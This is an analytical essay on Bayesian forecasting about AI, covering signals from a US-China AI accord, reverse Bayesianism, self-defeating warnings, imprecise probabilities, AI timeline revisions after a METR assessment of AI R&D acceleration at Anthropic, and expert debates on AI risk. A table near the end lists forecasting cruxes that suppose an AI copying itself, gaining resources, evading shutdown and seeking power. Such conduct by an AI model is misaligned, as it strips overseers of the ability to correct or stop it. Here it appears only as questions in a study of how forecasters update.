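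Other signs of follow-through will arrive sooner. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps are easy to check but bear more directly on the companies' intentions than on the government's. They may also demand little of the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document sets up no common auditor or testing method, so a company could look for a lenient auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, regards this kind of gap as a giant loophole, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules. A critical audit that led a company to hold back a profitable model would be much better evidence than hiring an auditor.

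Bayes' rule still works here, since the likelihood ratio is near 1 when sincere and insincere governments would act alike. But the analyst has to imagine what an insincere government would do, which is the hard part. The ratio can also change once people know how analysts interpret evidence. If everyone treats hiring an auditor as proof of good faith, companies acting in bad faith will hire auditors too, and hiring one will no longer be useful evidence.

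### Futures missing from the map

The likelihoods of the named scenarios are guesses, but the team can use each scenario's story to judge how probable a signal would be. The catch-all has no story. Its likelihood is an average over every future that nobody has described, weighted by the probabilities of those futures, which are also unknown. For the official channel, the team simply used an average value of 0.4.

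This choice has only a small effect on the named scenarios. With 0.05, the opening of the channel would have raised the probability of a slowdown to 24%, and with 0.95 to 19%, compared with 21% originally. The ratio between the probabilities of a slowdown and open rivalry would have been the same in all three cases. The catch-all's own probability, however, would have ranged from 1% to 22%. A team with a small catch-all can therefore compare its named scenarios fairly safely, but it shouldn't claim to have measured the chance of something nobody has thought of.

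Sooner or later somebody does think of something new. Suppose that after the channel opens, the team realises that one company might become more powerful than either government. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a theory of how beliefs should change when people become aware of new possibilities. Its central rule leaves the relative probabilities of the old possibilities alone. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes this as an equation for any two events E and F that the person already knew about:

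new P(E) / new P(F) = old P(E) / old P(F)

When evidence rules out some possibilities, Bayes' rule removes them and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain. Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because it adds possibilities instead, keeping the ratios between the probabilities of those already there. If the team later rules out the new scenario, it gets its old probabilities back.

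The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new scenario should get. If the team gives it 15%, every old probability shrinks to 85% of its former value. But this map already had a catch-all for undescribed futures, which included the new scenario. The team could reasonably move, say, six percentage points from the catch-all to the new scenario and leave the others unchanged.

| Scenario | Before the discovery | All entries give up a share | Only the catch-all gives up points |
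|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated slowdown | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| Open rivalry | 40% | 34% | 40% |
| Technical plateau | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| National control after an incident | 16% | 14% | 16% |
| One company outgrows both governments | – | 15% | 6% |
| Catch-all | 11% | 9% | 5% |

In both columns, open rivalry remains nearly twice as probable as a slowdown. The last column seems more natural if the team really had set aside the catch-all's 11% for surprises. If the new scenario should get 15%, the catch-all was too small and the probabilities of the other scenarios have to fall.

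The original theory didn't cover people who expect to be surprised. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended it to people who assign a probability to discovering consequences they can't yet imagine. Their extension gives the catch-all's prior a respectable basis but doesn't supply the missing likelihood, because a forecaster who expects a surprise can't tell from that alone whether it would make a US-China channel more probable.

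Keeping the old ratios is also wrong when the discovery is itself evidence about the existing scenarios, a possibility that *Unforeseen Evidence* discusses. Suppose the team learns of a way to train powerful models on small, scattered groups of chips. It has to add a scenario in which many groups do this in secret. It should also lower the probability of a negotiated slowdown relative to open rivalry, because inspectors could no longer check an agreement by watching large data centres. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the theory so that a discovery can rule out situations that had seemed possible.

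Adding a scenario also carries a practical risk, because the team must estimate how likely the channel was to open under that scenario after it has already opened. A team that invents a scenario after seeing the evidence will tend to write one that explains the evidence, and then assign the evidence a high likelihood under it. The team fixed its other likelihoods in advance to prevent this.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

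Like Kennedy's warning over Cuba, a published forecast can help prevent the event it concerns. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider. Liao wants governments to work out how AI errors could start a war before such an error happens. If they do, his prediction may turn out to be false because people believed it.

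Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious AI accident between the American and Chinese militaries if nobody acts, and a 5% chance if both governments do. They will act only if a trusted forecaster publishes a number above 30%. Any forecast above 30% then lowers the chance to 5%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%, so the forecaster cannot publish an accurate number.

If governments' precautions change gradually with the published forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after everyone has read it. Suppose higher forecasts prompt more precautions, so that the chance of an accident is 40% multiplied by one minus the published forecast. A forecast of about 29% would then remain correct. To find it, the forecaster has to predict how readers will react, which may be harder than predicting the accident.

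The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast can't influence the event. In the first example, suppose the forecaster publishes 40%, both governments act and no accident happens. On the 0 to 1 scale, the forecaster scores 0.16, while a rival who said 5% scores 0.0025. The rival looks far more accurate, but if the governments had listened to the rival, the chance of an accident would have been 40%.

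Government action also makes it harder to learn from what happens next. If nobody had acted, a period without an accident would have been some evidence that the danger was never serious, because it had a 60% chance if the danger was real and perhaps 95% if it wasn't. Once the governments have acted, such a period is about 95% likely either way. Its likelihood ratio is then about 1, so it doesn't support sceptics who will say it proves the danger was never serious.

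Publishing conditional forecasts solves part of the problem. The forecaster can say "40% if nobody acts, 5% if both governments do", and neither number becomes wrong because people respond to it. Organisers can later score only the number whose condition came true, and the other is usually the one that persuaded people to act. Keeping a forecast secret helps only if its readers can't affect the outcome, but the officials who most need a warning usually can.

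Forecasts can also help cause what they predict. Trump said there would be a winner in the contest over AI and "probably" no second place, according to IANS. A Chinese leader who believed this would have a strong reason to race and would be less likely to accept limits. Growing rivalry may therefore not be independent evidence for such a forecast, because the forecast may have caused some of it.

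### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers conclude that a forecaster in this position shouldn't give a single number. In a 1921 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, John Maynard Keynes argued that some arguments have probabilities that nobody can put a number on. Weirich adds in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that thinking harder can't make up for missing information. A forecaster who has no basis for choosing between ratios of 1.5 and 5 won't find one by thinking longer.

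The usual alternative is to keep a set of probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard assumption is that the forecaster updates every member of the set by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. A prior of 20% with a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 5 gives a range from 27% to 56%. If the prior also ranges from 10% to 30%, the result runs from 14% to 68%.

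The wide range reflects how little the forecaster knows, but, oddly, new evidence can make a range wider whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose a forecaster gives exactly 50% to the claim that two governments have signed a secret agreement. A stranger who knows the answer either always tells the truth or always says the opposite. The forecaster can only put the chance that the stranger is truthful somewhere between 10% and 90%, and thinks the stranger's truthfulness is unrelated to whether the agreement exists.

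If the stranger says there is an agreement, the probability of one equals the chance that the stranger is truthful, so it ranges from 10% to 90%. If the stranger denies it, the probability equals the chance that the stranger is lying, which has the same range. The forecaster therefore knows before asking that either answer will replace a precise opinion with almost none. Philosophers call this dilation. Critics treat it as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities, since evidence is supposed to help. Eva and Stern reply in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to lose opinions in this way, so the problem isn't specific to using ranges.

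Ranges also make decisions harder. The forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* points out that the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value has no clear meaning when the probability is a range, because different probabilities in the range may favour different options. One substitute, maximality, ranks one option above another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the range.

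In the budget example, splitting the money beats spending it all on verification throughout the range from 14% to 68%, so the government can rule out verification. Spending it all on defence beats splitting at 14%, by 74 to 67, but loses at 68%, by 53 to 75, so maximality permits both. The government must choose between them on other grounds, for instance by comparing the largest regret, which favours splitting.

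The philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets to argue that this freedom goes too far. Adapted to an AI agreement, the first bet pays $15 if there is no agreement and loses $10 if there is one. The second pays $15 if there is an agreement and loses $10 if not. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. With a range from 14% to 68%, each bet has a positive expected value under some probabilities and a negative one under others, so someone who considers the bets one at a time may refuse both and give up the sure $5. A defender can answer that a person who knows both bets are coming should plan for the pair and accept them together. Chandler, who takes up the dispute, notes that imprecise models have become increasingly influential in fields from engineering to economics.

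Ranges are also hard to score. The Brier score requires a single probability, and a forecaster who always says "1% to 99%" can avoid being wrong almost every time without giving useful forecasts. Choosing the range from 1.5 to 5 takes judgement, and a colleague could ask why it doesn't start at 1.2.

Hill (2018) defends a way of deciding under severe uncertainty that takes account of how confident people are in their beliefs. One way to apply it is to demand more confidence when more is at stake. For a small budget, the government might rely on the range from 27% to 56%, within which splitting the money is never worse than spending it all on defence. For a very large budget, it might insist on the wider range from 14% to 68%, which does not settle the choice.

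## What to do when the evidence surprises the model

A range of likelihoods helps when the forecaster can roughly foresee the evidence. Sometimes, though, the forecaster sees a result that the model had given almost no chance. Applying Bayes' rule then produces a large revision. But a surprising result may also mean that there was a measurement error or that the model is wrong, and the right revision depends on which explanation is correct.

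The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, ran into this problem in public. It forecasts the automation of AI research and has published its revisions since April 2025, usually with reasons. Its recent forecasts use three milestones:

- Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding;
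- Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI;
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### From AI 2027 to August 2026

The group's first forecast, AI 2027, is a story published in April 2025 that describes, month by month, how AI systems take over AI research. By March 2027, the leading company in the story has a superhuman coder. It does the work of the best human programmer, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies.

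The story moves faster than its authors' central forecasts. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by one of the authors, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept 2027 partly because it was still his single most probable year. Other team members had later medians, and the essay suggests reading the story as faster than about 80% of possible futures.

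A quantitative model accompanied the story, and in June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal attacked it in detail. One version of the model assumed that the length of tasks AI systems could handle would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 and the one after that 4.9, and even infinitely many doublings take only 60 months in total. Under this assumption, the present ability of AI hardly affects the forecast. Suppose the milestone is 15 doublings away, which would take 48 months. If today's systems could only manage tasks a thousand times shorter, the milestone would be 25 doublings away, but reaching it would take just 56 months. Because a thousandfold difference in the main measurement changes the date by only eight months, new measurements give very little reason to update the forecast. The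 forecast also used other growth patterns, so the objection did not apply to all of it.

In December 2025 the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation three to five years later. The change came more from remodelling than from new data. The largest reason was that the new model was built with a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, an assumption that became important a year later.

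AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved the dates earlier again. The forecasting model relied on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. New systems had continued a fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

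By August, the group had grown uneasy about time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate how far away that milestone is, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that present uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If present uplift was 1.2, the top of the range that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found in an experiment, the same calculation gives May 2029,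 only a year later.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The authors described the August change as slight. All three methods gave similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust. But the methods differed only in how they set one input, the effective computing power that an Automated Coder requires. The rest of the model was the same each time, so the dates could have agreed even if the rest was wrong.

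### What METR found at Anthropic

The surprise came on 5 November 2026 with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on its unreleased models, computing power and staff, but did not pay METR.

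The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's score rose before and after October 2025 and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval allows for noise in the scores but not for every choice the analysts made. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because the method had understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising.

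METR also noted that the old rate may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The old rate is the denominator, so if normal progress is 25% faster than Anthropic's was in those years, a ratio of 1.9 becomes 1.5. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could also overstate the real improvement.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Staff described AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It guessed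 that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, while other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot properly check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

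The AI Futures Project responded five days later. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If speed doubles and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, the speed-up due to AI is 1.8-fold. If AI supplies 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74-fold.

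This is a stronger claim than saying AI makes each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so if a company's staff worked 1.7 times as fast, its research would normally speed up by less than that. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026 at less than 4%.

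### Keeping the futures that fit

The AI Futures Model is a simulation. It draws a value for each uncertain input, such as how much computing power an Automated Coder needs, calculates how AI would develop with those values, and repeats this many times. The August forecast summarized all the simulated futures. In November the group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about the amount METR's estimates implied. In half of these, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027.

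Throwing away the futures that do not match is Bayesian conditioning. For any simulated future *s*, Bayes' rule says:

P(s | evidence) = P(evidence | s) × P(s) / P(evidence)

A filter assigns a likelihood of 1 to every future that matches the evidence and 0 to every other future. The forecaster who learned that talks had opened did this by hand, cutting 100 possible futures to 28.

The futures that survive filtering share other features that the forecaster can check. In the median surviving future, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher, meaning it was as good at judging which experiments are worth running. If interviews with researchers showed that AI's taste was far worse, the forecaster would have reason to doubt these futures even though they match the speed-up.

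The group then added a second condition, that the speed-up due to AI had been 1.2 in May. This moved the forecast later, because in most of the futures that matched only the November figure, the speed-up had grown faster between May and November. A future that goes from 1.05 to 1.7 in half a year will probably reach full automation sooner than one that goes from 1.2 to 1.7.

Two measurements can therefore provide more evidence than one, but their errors may be related. For example, a baseline that was too low could inflate METR's estimates for both months. Treating the estimates as independent would then count the same mistake twice.

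### Allowing for a bad measurement

The hard filter treats 1.7 as a fact, although METR was far from certain of it. A forecaster can instead keep every simulated future and weight each one by how probable the measurement would be if that future were real. An invented example with 1,000 futures shows how much this matters.

Suppose the measurement is 1.7 and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A future in which the true speed-up is x then gets the weight

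w = exp(−(x − 1.7)² / (2 × 0.2²))

| True speed-up in November | Simulated futures | Those with a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 | Weight | Futures after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 500 | 25 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 1.3 | 320 | 48 | 0.14 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 60 | 0.61 | 91 |
| 1.7 | 30 | 24 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 157 | | 170 |

Before the measurement, the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is about 16%. A hard filter keeps only the last 30 futures, which raises the chance to 80%. Weighting the futures instead raises it to 40%, or to only 27% if the standard deviation is 0.3.

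The weighted forecast is lower because the simulation began with five times as many futures at 1.5 as at 1.7. A measurement of 1.7 is therefore more likely to have come from a true value of 1.5 with a moderate error than from a true value of 1.7. After weighting, futures at 1.5 make up 54% of the total. The filter can't reflect this because it discards futures at 1.5 as completely as those at 1.1.

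Unless the measurement is very precise, weighting should usually give a later date than filtering. When a model gives less than 4% to everything at or above the measured value, weighting brings back much more probability from below that value than from above it. Measurement error doesn't always make the forecast less dramatic, though, because METR's range extends up to 3 and a real simulation would include some futures above 1.7, which weighting would also bring back.

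Estimates may also become less precise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in another METR publication from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A forecaster who assumes the same margin of error for each new estimate would then become overconfident.

### Allowing for a bad model

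The third possibility is that METR measured correctly and the model is wrong. Neither filtering nor weighting can reveal this, because both work only with futures that the model can produce. A forecaster who filters gets an equally confident answer whether the evidence had a 30% or a 3% chance under the model.

The missing information is P(evidence), the number that Bayes' rule divides by. In the five-scenario map, this was the 37.5% chance that the channel would open. Within one model, dividing by it only makes the probabilities add up to 100%. When several models are compared, P(evidence) is each model's likelihood, and the evidence should shift probability away from models that assigned it a low probability and toward models that assigned it a higher one.

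Suppose a forecaster thinks the simulation described above has an 80% chance of being roughly right. The remaining 20% goes to a rival model in which AI progress occasionally jumps, then returns to a slower trend. The November speed-up had a 3% chance under the simulation and a 15% chance under the rival. The simulation's weight is now 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 and the rival's is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030, so the simulation's probability falls from 80% to 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.030), or about 44%.

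Suppose that, once updated on the November result, the simulation gives an 80% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and the rival model gives 50%. The forecaster's probability should be 0.44 × 80% + 0.56 × 50%, or 63%. A rival model that predicted research would speed up even more once automation began would raise the forecast instead. The surprise reduces confidence in the old model, but whether the date should move earlier or later depends on what might replace that model.

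Lifland and colleagues did not rely on the filtered model alone. They also made several simpler forecasts of when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
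| The trend in how much of Anthropic's research Claude automates continues | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The two dates in the second row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Those in the third depend on whether it uses staff reports or assumes no meaningful automation a year earlier. This comparison offers more protection than the three methods in August did, because some of the calculations leave out most of the model's parts. The calculations still aren't independent, since nearly all of them rely on data from Anthropic, and some on the same staff surveys.

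The authors all concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would come before 2028. They tried different inputs and structures to find out why their model had failed, but reached no strong conclusion.

In their August inputs, Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at about 2. Coding is only part of AI research, which also depends on computing power, so an uplift of 2 should speed up overall progress by much less than a factor of 1.7. Either AI was already helping programmers far more than he thought, or it was helping with other parts of research, or METR's estimate was too high. The December 2025 rebuild had reduced this kind of early speed-up.

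Repairing a model after a surprise poses the same problem as inventing a scenario to explain a signal the team has already seen. Many different changes to the inputs would make a 1.7-fold speed-up look probable, and they would imply different dates, so the repaired model needs to be tested on data that nobody used to repair it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how such a test can work. It fitted several curves to the past scores of AI systems and compared how well each predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration.

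### Other explanations for the speed-up

Critics who doubt the November forecast mostly offer other explanations for METR's data. In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a much stronger family of models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and argued that a single jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. METR had argued against a jump with no later acceleration, but dprkay's version includes both a jump and acceleration. If it is right, Anthropic's progress is still accelerating, but less of the past year's gain comes from a trend that will continue.

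More data could distinguish between these explanations. On METR's trend, the index rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15. Over the next six months, the index would rise by about 15 points on METR's trend, about 12 on dprkay's, and only about 8 if there was a jump without acceleration. Six months of data might be enough to rule out a jump without acceleration, but probably not to choose between the two trends.

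Anthropic may also have been catching up. Earlier in 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's revenue growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. A company can copy ideas that its rivals have already shown to work, so a fast year for one laboratory does not necessarily mean a fast year for the field. The estimate of 1.4 with all developers included is consistent with this explanation, though METR offered others.

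Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the broadest criticism, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. On real research work at OpenAI, AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks about 16 minutes long, after Naam adjusts the length upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools. At Google, the length is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration.

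A fixed gap between benchmarks and real work would only delay the forecast outcomes. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which is more damaging to the forecasts. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon lengthened much more slowly than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, simple extrapolations give dates that are too early.

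But Naam's figures and METR's measure different things. A researcher who hands over dozens of 16-minute tasks a day could work much faster even if AI never finished a long project alone, and METR found that Anthropic's staff used AI mostly for short tasks like these. Naam's evidence counts more against the filtered futures than against METR's measurement, because those futures usually require AI with the judgement of a median researcher. He had little Anthropic data, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

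Other readers complained that the forecasters should not have been surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before. He thought anyone who now had to make a major update had made a mistake earlier. There was also evidence in July, before the August forecast, when Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analyzed Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code was as good as the old, every economic model he tried implied that AI had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

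A surprise alone does not prove that the forecaster made a mistake, since events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen. It is better evidence of a mistake when the forecaster overlooked public information, such as Kwa's argument. But some of the evidence was not public, because METR's estimate depended partly on unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Forecasters who saw only released models could reasonably have expected less.

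### Later, then earlier

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revised a similar forecast by judgement, without filtering simulations. Earlier in 2026 he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, because AI systems had done better than he expected on very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. This change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, compared with 3.5 for the weights and more than 20 for the hard filter in the invented example.

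Working backwards like this makes a judgement easier to question. A colleague could ask Greenblatt whether such software results were twice as likely if full automation was coming by 2028. His method let him discount doubtful evidence without specifying an error distribution, but he was still surprised in November. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

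A coherent forecast can reverse direction when the evidence does, so Kokotajlo's revisions to later dates in 2025 and earlier dates in 2026 do not by themselves show indecision. One series of forecasts is also far too little data for the test that compares movement with initial uncertainty. The reasons for each revision are more informative. In April 2026, the group responded mostly to new measurements, as Bayes' rule requires. Kokotajlo's decision to require a time horizon of one year instead of three was a looser judgement, though new evidence prompted it.

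The December 2025 revision is harder to defend as updating. If better modelling moves a date by three to five years, the earlier forecast missed something the forecasters could have worked out from what they already knew. Few people could work out everything on such a hard question, but forecasters can anticipate rebuilding their models again and widen today's forecast to allow for it.

Suppose a model's date for a milestone has a standard deviation of two years, and past rebuilds have typically moved it by three years in either direction. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of 2² + 3², or 3.6 years. Assuming a bell curve, the chance that the milestone arrives at least two years before the median rises from 16% to 29%. An arrival that early would still count against the model, but it would be much less surprising.

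Lifland's August forecast covered a wide range of dates, with a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 10% chance of a date after October 2070. Even so, his November revision was large. Suppose the August figures implied a 15% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and that "likely" in November meant 55%. To justify that change, everything he learned in those three months, taken together, would have to be about seven times as probable if the milestone was coming by then as if it was not. That ratio is easy to defend if METR's estimate is close to the truth, and much harder if the true speed-up was 1.3.

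The end of 2027 may not settle whether the forecasters were right to revise by so much. All the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, but the authors published quickly because they wanted companies and governments to slow it. If companies do, that assumption will fail, and the lack of a Superhuman AI Researcher by then will be little evidence either way.

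## Whether AI forecasters change their minds as they said they would

The AI Futures Project explained its November revision after METR had published its findings. In a stricter test of updating, forecasters say beforehand how much an event would change their forecasts, then forecast again after it happens.

In the running example, suppose the forecaster says in advance that the opening of talks on verification would raise its forecast of a US-China agreement from 20% to 43%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3. The talks open, and the forecaster now says 28%. The odds have risen from 0.25 to 0.39, a ratio of about 1.6. In log-odds, the forecaster has moved only 40% as far as it said it would.

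The forecaster may have a good reason for not updating as they said they would. Other news may have arrived in the meantime, or the talks may involve junior officials when the forecaster had imagined ministers. Organisers can limit both problems by describing the event precisely and asking again soon after it. They should also ask again if the event doesn't happen, because there will be no headline to prompt a revision. Without talks, this forecaster should fall to 11%.

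### Months of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected many advance statements from forecasters about how they would update their views on AI. It began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and gave experts and superforecasters incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much.

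Some readers blamed the tournament's format, suspecting that the superforecasters had met the arguments about AI only briefly, among a dozen other questions. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and its wider circle had recommended most of them.

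Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour calls in which a member of each group summarised the other's views. Participants forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
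|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, so the news probably influenced those three at least as much as the sceptics did. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

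Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle, because a closing survey showed that each group could state the other's case fairly well. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong in a short time and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group thought that progress was fast and that nobody knew how to make powerful AI reliably do what people want. It also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary replied that such arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade careful people with good records is strong evidence against it. Another thought the concerned group had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory.

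Participants in other adversarial collaborations seldom change sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that the usual result was a better understanding of the problem, not a clear winner. The peer-reviewed version of the AI study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), has a subtitle about exploring the "limits" of the method.

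### What each side said would move it

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, events whose outcome by 2030 would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. They gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers worked out what these implied if it didn't. These are the medians for six of the events:

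| Event by 2030 | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI kills many people in one event and more in another | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable its own AI after it seeks power | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
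| A cyberattack kills or injures at least 100 people | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by the value of information, which McCaslin and colleagues also used in the conditional trees study, and by the value of discrimination. The second measure compares two people's present disagreement with the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. The METR question ranked highest. Across all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the pair with the median result was "Blake", a sceptic at 0.2%, and "Yael", at 22.9%.

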